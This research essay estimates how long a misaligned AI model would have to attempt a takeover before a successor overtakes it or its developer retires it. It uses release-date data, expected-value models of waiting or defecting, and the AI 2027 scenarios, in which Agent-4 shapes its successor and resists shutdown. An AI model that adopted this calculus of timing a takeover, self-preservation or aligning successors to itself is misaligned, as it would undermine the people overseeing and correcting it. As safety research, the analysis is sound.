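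Greenblatt's account depends on whether a misaligned model's chance of success is rising or falling. If safety measures improve faster than capabilities, even the newest models become less likely to succeed over time, so a misaligned one must either act soon or do useful work for its developer. If capabilities improve faster, a misaligned model can wait.

That trend follows the most capable AIs at each date, but a particular model's chance of success can fall over time even while the overall danger grows. Suppose the newest model at the start of a year has a 2% chance of success, and the newest model at the end of the year has a 10% chance. The older model is no more capable than before, but it may now face defences meant for a much stronger system.

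Time can also help the older system. The reason Wiblin gave for a system to wait was that AIs will make up a growing part of the economy and control more physical power. A model can also gain users after it has been overtaken. Being overtaken lowers its chances of success only if the newer model hinders it more than these gains help it.

*Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the decision as a trade-off between improving chances and what it calls "goal decay". If the system waits, further training may change its goals, or its developer may abandon it because a better model has appeared. In an invented case, a system has a 2% chance of success now, gains one percentage point a month, and has a 10% risk each month of losing its goals or its opportunity:

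prospects after t months = (2% + 1% × t) × 0.9^t

The system's chance of success peaks at about 4.3% after seven or eight months, so it would do best to wait that long. If the monthly risk were 40%, waiting one month would lower its chance from 2% to 1.8%, and it would do better to act immediately. In this example, the benefit of waiting even one month disappears only when the monthly risk of being superseded reaches one third, which is quite high.

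The post's guess is that abandonment is a smaller yearly risk to the system than changes to its goals during training. But abandonment is harder for the system to prevent, so it could still limit how long the system has to act, even if the system has found a way to protect its goals.

### Would the successor have different goals?

Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that improved AIs threaten their unimproved originals just as smarter-than-human AIs threaten people. In a shorter version, Salib adds that a successor that ended up with different goals would want to keep them rather than return to the original's. An AI that wanted a more capable successor would therefore face the problem of aligning that successor to itself, which elifland and niplav call the successor alignment problem in *Successor alignment*.

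Salib concludes that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. That restraint would do little to keep today's models from being overtaken, because their developers decide when to build successors.

Being overtaken might not limit a misaligned system much if its successors share its goals. GPT-6 and GPT-8 would have much the same architecture and training data, so if that kind of training tends to produce an interest in data structure X, GPT-8 will probably have it too. GPT-6 will then have reason to support GPT-8 without any agreement between them. Carlsmith finds this one of the most worrying ways in which scheming could arise.

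The similarity may extend to rival developers' models. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be closer to those of another company's model, if it was trained similarly, than to those of a given person. About half of leading models lose first place to another developer's model, so if Carlsmith is right, the new leader might still have similar goals.

Redwood Research is more doubtful that goals will converge. If many different goals are compatible with good performance in training, two misaligned models could easily end up with different ones. Convergence also doesn't help if each model's goal is to keep itself running, because achieving one model's goal does nothing for the other's. Some systems may not have settled values, which makes it harder for them to judge whether a successor would agree with them.

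One commenter on the forum LessWrong doubts that a model would care only about taking over, identify with later models and wait several generations for one of them to act. Someone replied by asking what would happen if all misaligned models were perfectly allied and didn't mind which of them succeeded. Waiting would then make sense whenever a later model had a better chance of succeeding. If the commenter is right, few systems would count on their successors, which supports the premise that goals differ. But the commenter also doubts that a model would develop such single-minded goals, which weakens the premise that goals last.

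### Making each generation's goals different

Developers could try to make successive models less alike. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes varying the random seed, the architecture or the order of the training data, so that each generation forms different initial goals. Developers would still try to align every generation with people, but they would also want a misaligned second generation to have different goals from the first.

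The proposal comes with a simple inequality for when a misaligned AI would cooperate with people:

value of compensation × chance that humans win anyway > (value of AI takeover − value of compensation) × chance that its own defection is decisive

Suppose the AI values compensation at 5 units and a takeover by successors that share its goals at 100. Humans have a 50% chance of winning even if it defects, and its defection has a 5% chance of deciding the outcome. The expected loss from defecting is 2.5 units (50% of 5) and the expected gain is 4.75 (5% of the difference between 100 and 5), so it defects. If varied training reduced the value of a successor's takeover to 10, the expected gain would fall to 0.25 and the AI would cooperate.

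In that example, the AI can gain power only through its successors. If a system had a real chance of gaining power by itself, varied training would remove one reason for it to wait, because its successor would no longer carry on its goals. That could make it more urgent for the system to act before it is overtaken. The proposal is safest for systems too weak to succeed alone, which are also the systems its supporters mainly want to use it on.

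Varied training might also fail to change the goals that matter. If a model's task largely determines its goals, personal assistants, for example, will tend to develop similar goals no matter how developers shuffle the data. The proposal acknowledges this and leaves open whether there is a cheap way to change them.

### Could an older system shape its successor?

Models already write much of the code at leading AI companies and help produce training data, so an older system may help build the next one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a question about this in its tests of misalignment, where the misaligned answer is for a model to make its successor primarily loyal to the model's own values. Choosing that answer would show that a model is willing to influence its successor, but not that it is able to.

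Redwood Research gives two reasons to think a misaligned system would find it hard to align its successor with its own values. First, the developer has, by assumption, failed to align the older system, and it isn't clear why that system would do better with its successor, especially while hiding the attempt and getting less feedback on its progress. Second, the older system may have had little time to work out what its values are, and so be unsure what to aim for.

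The more of the development work AI does, the easier it would be for a model to influence its successor. A model that scores some of its successor's answers has far less influence than one that runs the whole training process. Greenblatt worries about the second case, in which a company has automated its research and its staff can no longer follow what is happening. The premise that a model cannot carry its influence forward is therefore likely to weaken as automation increases.

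Even full automation of AI development would help a system shape only its own developer's next model. The system would have little influence over how a rival developer trained its next model. If the rival's model had different goals, the older system's influence would matter only if its own developer's next model could compete.

A successor with different goals might still repay an older system for its help. But GPT-6, for example, may have to decide whether to help before GPT-8 exists, and once GPT-8 has the power to repay the favour, it no longer needs to. Yudkowsky, whose views Carlsmith discusses, thinks AIs could solve this by predicting each other's decisions well enough to trust one another. Carlsmith thinks this may be too much to assume of neural networks that are only somewhat better than humans.

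People have an advantage here, because they can talk to the older system and make promises before it decides. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* argues that a roughly human-level AI would find people easier to trust than an unknown future model. The paper makes this claim less confidently for systems well above human level, which might be able to make binding agreements with one another.

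### What preserved weights change

Retirement can be reversed if the developer keeps the model's weights, as Anthropic has promised to do for its public models. A stored model cannot act, but it also gets no further training, which might gradually erode its goals. If people ran it again years later, it would have the same goals as when it was retired.

Under the deal Redwood Research proposes, the foundation might have to make sure that the developer keeps the model's weights and records of what it did. People with better tools could later examine them, decide whether the model had kept its side of the agreement, and release the money. Such a deal could appeal to a model with patient goals, but not to one that strongly prefers to have resources now.

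Preserving a model's weights weakens the fourth premise, but only if someone later chooses to restore the model or pay it. A misaligned successor that gained control would have no obvious reason to restore a predecessor with different goals. A promise to keep the weights therefore gives an older system a stake in people remaining in control.

How much that stake is worth depends on the system's goals. A model that wants to exist, or to help with a cause people already support, could reasonably hope to get some of what it wants after retirement. A model whose goals would harm people could expect much less, even if its developer kept the weights forever.

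### Systems too weak for a deadline to matter

A deadline makes waiting less attractive, but it doesn't make a takeover attempt more likely to succeed. A system with almost no chance of succeeding before its successor arrives may have nothing to gain by hurrying. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* pointed out that an AI less powerful than the rest of the world combined would probably consider other ways to achieve its goals first. The post's writer agreed that takeover seems much less interesting when it is unlikely to succeed.

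The calculation below adapts Saklakov's model to show how good the odds of success would have to be. It keeps the discount factor at 0.99, sets the cost to zero and adds a chance that the attempt fails, in which case the AI receives nothing.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Chance of success needed to justify acting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% (certain after the current step) | 1% |

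A more urgent threat greatly lowers the chance of success a system would need before acting. Even so, an early system in Redwood Research's sense, with less than a 1% chance of success, would not act in any of these cases. A more patient system would accept worse odds. The threat in the table is shutdown, which is more severe than losing first place, since an overtaken model can keep collecting its reward.

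The calculation assumes that normal operation is worth something to the system. Carlsmith considers a model that wants as many paperclips as possible and could make a dozen during training, or 10^70 if it took over. Such a model might accept a tiny chance of success because it has almost nothing to lose. If it had a more modest goal, such as making at least one paperclip, it would prefer the dozen it can make now to a small chance of taking over. The weakness objection is therefore strongest for systems that can get much of what they want under human control.

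Very strong systems may not face much of a deadline either, because a system that can prevent a successor from threatening it can choose when to act. The argument applies best to systems in between, which have a real chance now but would lose much of it once a stronger model arrived. Nobody knows how wide that range is. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it can fully automate AI research, which is also when it might gain more influence over its successor.

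All of this assumes that the system judges its chances well. Another commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* expects the first systems capable of a takeover to vary, with some acting too early and others waiting too long. A reply argues that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational, and that reckless action would come mainly from weaker ones. The first commenter answers that a system could reason well about the world but badly about its own values and future versions of itself, and it would have to judge both when deciding whether to wait for a successor.

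## How long a window do the measured intervals give?

A misaligned system in first place could have a window of seven weeks to more than two years, depending on which event would reduce its chances. The best-known figure, seven weeks, applies only to a narrow version of the concern. If a successor must be noticeably better to hinder the older system, three to six months is a better estimate.

### Which interval fits which worry

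The table lists each interval measured so far and the assumption under which it would be the right one to use. Times start at the model's release, except in the third row, where they start on the day the developer took first place.

| What closes the window | Usual time | When this is the right clock |
|---|---|---|
| A better model comes out, by any margin | about 7 weeks | Only the most capable system has a real chance |
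| A newer model clearly outclasses the system | about 3 to 6 months | A successor gets in the way only if it is noticeably better |
| The developer loses first place to a rival | median 78 days, but from 22 to 216 | Models from the same developer share the system's goals, and rivals' models do not |
| The developer retires the system | about 1 to 2.5 years | The system needs only to be running, whatever its rank |

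Seven weeks is the right figure only if a tiny advantage is decisive. A new leader usually scores about two ECI points higher than the old one, which is less than the measurement error. Even that gap might matter in a direct, winner-take-all contest between two AI systems. It could also matter if the developer immediately moved its most sensitive work to its best model, because the older system would then lose access to that work. But that move would happen when staff first used the new model, possibly months before its release, so a public ranking would be a poor guide to the date.

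The better measure for the main argument is the time until a newer model clearly outclasses the system, because a successor needs a real difference in ability to lower the older system's chances, whether by competing with it or by helping people defend themselves. Even three to six months may be too short an estimate of the window, because people need time to put a better model to use. Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview in early April 2026, and the unusually high number of disclosed software flaws came about two months later, in June.

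If a model can expect its developer's next model to share its goals, the relevant interval is the developer's time in first place. This varies widely by company. OpenAI has had three stretches of about six or seven months, while Google DeepMind's two lasted 22 and 23 days. A misaligned Gemini model would therefore have had far less time than an equally capable misaligned OpenAI model.

Retirement is the relevant deadline for a system that could do what it wants whatever its rank, for example by hiding flaws in the software it writes. Such a system could wait for most of its public life, and it would have notice of when to stop waiting, because OpenAI and Anthropic publicly announce retirement dates at least two months ahead in nearly all cases. A system that depended on being first would have to plan without knowing its deadline, because no developer gives that kind of notice before releasing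 a model better than its rivals'.

### The odds that a plan fits inside a lead

The 16 leads from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro give some idea of those odds, and the calculations below use them. Based on Epoch AI's release dates, they lasted 51.9 days on average. A plan that began on the day a model took first place would fit inside the lead if the lead lasted at least as long as the plan.

For comparison, the simplest statistical model assumes that a leader is equally likely to lose first place on any day, no matter how long it has already led. The length of a lead then follows an exponential distribution:

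chance that a lead lasts at least t days = e^(−t / average lead)

For a 30-day plan, this gives e^(−30 / 51.9), or 56%.

| Length of plan | Leads that lasted long enough | Share | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13 of 16 | 81% | 56% |
| 60 days | 4 of 16 | 25% | 31% |
| 90 days | 2 of 16 | 13% | 18% |
| 100 days | 0 of 16 | 0% | 15% |

Real leads vary less in length than the exponential model predicts. Under that model, about five of the 16 leads would be shorter than 20 days and two would be longer than 100, but none were. If the model were right, the chance of no lead being shorter than 20 days would be about one in 500.

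The likely reason is that developers need time to build and test a model and tend to space out their releases, so a company that has just set a record rarely has something better ready the next week. As a lead gets older, rivals have had more time to finish their next models, and the chance of losing first place rises. The exponential model therefore understates the odds for a one-month plan and overstates them for a three-month plan.

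Sixteen leads are too few to rule out one of 100 days or more. Even if 17% of all leads lasted that long, a sample of 16 would have a one-in-20 chance of including none. A lead that long may already have occurred, since the July scores would give GPT-5.5 Pro a lead of more than four months. The leads since June 2026 also look less regular. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra both led for more than 60 days, while Fable 5.1 probably led for no more than three days. With these three included, 6 of 19 leads (32%) lasted at least 60 days, almost exactly the share the exponential model predicts.

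### How much time is left on an ordinary day

A system might not be ready to act on the day of its release. It might have to wait for an opportunity, such as a change in its permissions, which could come at any point in its lead. Its window is then the part of the lead that remains when the opportunity comes.

Suppose there have been only two leads, one of 20 days and one of 80. A day picked at random has an 80% chance of falling in the longer lead, where the average time left is 40 days. It has a 20% chance of falling in the shorter one, where the average is 10. The overall average is:

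0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 days

That is more than half the average lead, which would be 25 days, because long leads contain more of the days.

The same reasoning works for any number of leads. Each lead counts in proportion to its length, and the average time left in it is half its length. Multiplying the two brings in the square of the length:

average time left = average of the squared leads / (2 × average lead)

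The squares of the 16 leads average 3,218, so the average time left is 3,218 / (2 × 51.9), or 31 days. If every lead had lasted exactly 52 days, the average would be 26. Under the exponential model it would be 52, because how long a model had already led would not affect how much longer it stayed ahead. The actual figure is much closer to the one for equal leads.

The average hides a good deal of variation. On half of all days, the leader had less than 27 days left.

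A plan is much less likely to finish before a model loses its lead if it starts on a random day of that lead than if it starts at release. A 40-day lead, for example, has ten days on which a 30-day plan could start and still finish in time. Across all 16 leads, 368 of the 831 days (44%) left enough time for a 30-day plan, compared with 81% for plans that started at release. With a random start, the chance falls to 12% for a 60-day plan and 2% for a 90-day plan.

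These odds apply only if losing first place by any margin closes the window. The next table gives the figures for two of the other clocks, calculated from Epoch AI's September scores and the later releases, again for a plan that starts on the first day.

| Length of plan | Leader not yet clearly outclassed | Developer still in first place |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16 of 16 | 8 of 10 |
| 60 days | 16 of 16 | 7 of 10 |
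| 90 days | 13 of 16 | 3 of 10 |
| 120 days | 8 of 16 | 3 of 10 |
| 180 days | 3 or 4 of 16 | 3 of 10 |

Only two of the 16 leads lasted long enough for a 90-day plan, but 13 of the 16 leaders had still not been clearly outclassed after 90 days. The length of the window therefore depends much more on which of these two endpoints is used than on the choice of statistical model.

Developers' stretches in first place are the least regular. Three of the ten lasted at least 180 days, and the other seven lasted less than 90. The three long stretches make up 60% of the total time, so on a random day the leading developer had an average of 73 days left in first place, almost as long as the median stretch.

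### One model on every clock

OpenAI's o3 has enough published dates to go through all the clocks.

| Event | Date | Days since first showing | Days since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes o3's results | 20 December 2024 | 0 | |
| Release | 16 April 2025 | 117 | 0 |
| Overtaken, by o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 172 | 55 |
| Clearly outclassed, by GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 230 | 113 |
| OpenAI loses first place, to Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 333 | 216 |
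| OpenAI announces o3's retirement | 11 June 2026 | 538 | 421 |
| Removed from ChatGPT | 26 August 2026 | 614 | 497 |
| Retired on Azure | 16 October 2026 | 665 | 548 |
| Retired from OpenAI's API (due) | 11 December 2026 | 721 | 604 |

There is no evidence that o3 was misaligned in the sense used here, but the release dates show how long a misaligned model in its position would have had. By the simplest measure, it would have had 55 days, until the release of o3-pro. But o3-pro was an enhanced version of o3, so it would probably have had much the same goals. If so, the first successor that could have threatened those goals was GPT-5, which arrived after 113 days. If OpenAI's models all tended to share the same goals, the first threat would have been Gemini 3 Pro, which arrived after 216 days.

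Counting from OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024, instead of its release in April 2025, roughly triples the time until o3 lost first place, from 55 days to 172. It lengthens the time until retirement by only 19%. Uncertainty about when a model first existed therefore matters most for the shortest interval. Counting from the demonstration assumes that the model OpenAI showed was essentially the one it released.

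o3's retirement had little to do with the models that overtook it. OpenAI is due to shut down o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro on the same day, and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for both o3 and GPT-5. A system trying only to avoid retirement would have gained nothing by acting before GPT-5 was released.

### How long takeovers take in published scenarios

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so the only durations available for comparison come from scenarios, which are detailed stories about how one might happen. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), in which an invented company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that gradually take over its research. Agent-4, which appears in September 2027, is the first of these systems to work deliberately against the company. The story has two endings, and the durations here come from the one in which OpenBrain keeps using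 Agent-4 despite signs of misalignment.

The second scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes two assumptions from the first. OpenBrain's two main American rivals are only a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. The third scenario is Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025).

| Scenario | From | To | Time |
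|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 appears | Its successor, Agent-5, is in use | about 2 months |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 appears | People probably lose their last chance to keep control | 3 to 4 months |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 appears | Open takeover | nearly 3 years |
| AI Futures Project | Agent-4 appears | Agent-4 makes a deal for a share of future resources | about 3 months |
| Clymer | Early AI models that can operate a computer | Takeover | about 2 years |

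A window has to be long enough for a system to reach a position that people cannot reverse, which takes three to four months in *AI 2027*. It does not have to last until an open takeover. In that scenario, people have probably lost control by the end of December 2027, but nothing violent happens until mid-2030 because the AI systems are already winning and can make success more certain by waiting. Only 2 of the 16 leads from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro lasted at least three months, but half of the 16 leaders had not been clearly outclassed after 120 days.

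Agent-4 does not need that long, because it designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. It therefore loses nothing when it stops being the most capable system after two months. The deadline applies only if a system cannot carry its influence forward, so Agent-4 does not face one.

The scenario with close rivals is a much better example of a deadline. By late November, Agent-4 and an allied Chinese system estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. They could gather more resources by waiting, but they would lose their capability advantage, because the United States is using its greater computing power to improve Elara-3, a rival model that is on people's side. So they act, and settle for a deal when their first moves fail to start a wider war. The scenario's writer thinks they would eventually have succeeded with more time before Elara-3 pulled far ahead.

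The three months are longer than most leads on the ECI, but within the usual time before a model is clearly outclassed. Retirement would be a poor measure of Agent-4's window, because copies are already running elsewhere when the US president orders its shutdown in late October, less than two months after it appears. A shutdown date marks the end of the window only if the developer controls every copy.

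The two years in Clymer's scenario cover the whole story, including the development of U3, the system that takes over. U3 itself is therefore present for less than two years, so the scenario does not show that a single system would need that long.

The three scenarios give very weak evidence about how long a takeover would take. One of them deliberately reused the characters and starting timeline of an earlier one, so their similar durations aren't independent evidence. Kokotajlo, who worked on both, commented that the political events in the later one felt a bit too fast, though similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. *AI 2027* also states that capabilities could plausibly improve up to five times faster or slower than in its story. If that range applied to the two months between Agent-4 and Agent-5, the gap could be between 12 days and ten months.

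### From time in first place to a real window

No past leading model is known to have been capable of taking over, so none of these intervals is a measured window for takeover. They show how long a system would have had if it had been dangerous and if the event that ended the interval had reduced its chances. GPT-4 led for 352 days, for example, but had no realistic way to attempt a takeover. The record also cannot show whether a system would notice a deadline or respond to one.

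A model's rank is also different from its power. When the AI systems in the AI Futures Project scenario divide up future resources, Agent-4's Chinese ally gets twice Agent-4's share because it has more computing power and the trust of a stronger government. Elara-3's side starts with a weaker model and overtakes Agent-4 largely by having more chips. In reality, access to a model can change just as sharply while its score stays the same, as happened when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 19 days.

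Influence may instead grow after a model has lost first place, as customers connect it to more of their software. A system that depended on that influence could have its best opportunity many months after its lead ended. A model could also lose its most useful permissions while still ranked first, for example because its developer found signs of misalignment.

The hidden period makes both the start and the end of the window uncertain, because the successor also exists before its release. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027 but doesn't release it to the public until 2028. By then, people have probably lost control. A public ranking would not have shown when Agent-4's window started or ended.

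Something similar could already be true of real systems on a smaller scale. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model for at most 105 days (about three and a half months), because the modestly better Mythos 5 existed by the time Fable 5 came out. Public dates rarely show how long an internal lead could have lasted. This upper limit falls within the range for being clearly outclassed, but it can't be treated as typical because other developers publish fewer dates.

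Automated research could make past leads a poor guide to future ones. At the height of the story in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week, so the two months between Agent-4 and Agent-5 contain about nine years of progress at the earlier rate. Even if leads stayed at seven weeks, each successor could clearly outclass the old leader on its first day. The seven-week and three-to-six-month measures would then give the same window.

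A faster system could also do more in the same number of days. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, so seven weeks would give each copy nearly seven years of thinking time. Much of what a takeover requires would speed up less. OpenBrain's research is limited by computing power for experiments, and building factories or winning a government's trust takes time however fast a system thinks. People could also use fast AI systems for defence, if those systems were on their side.
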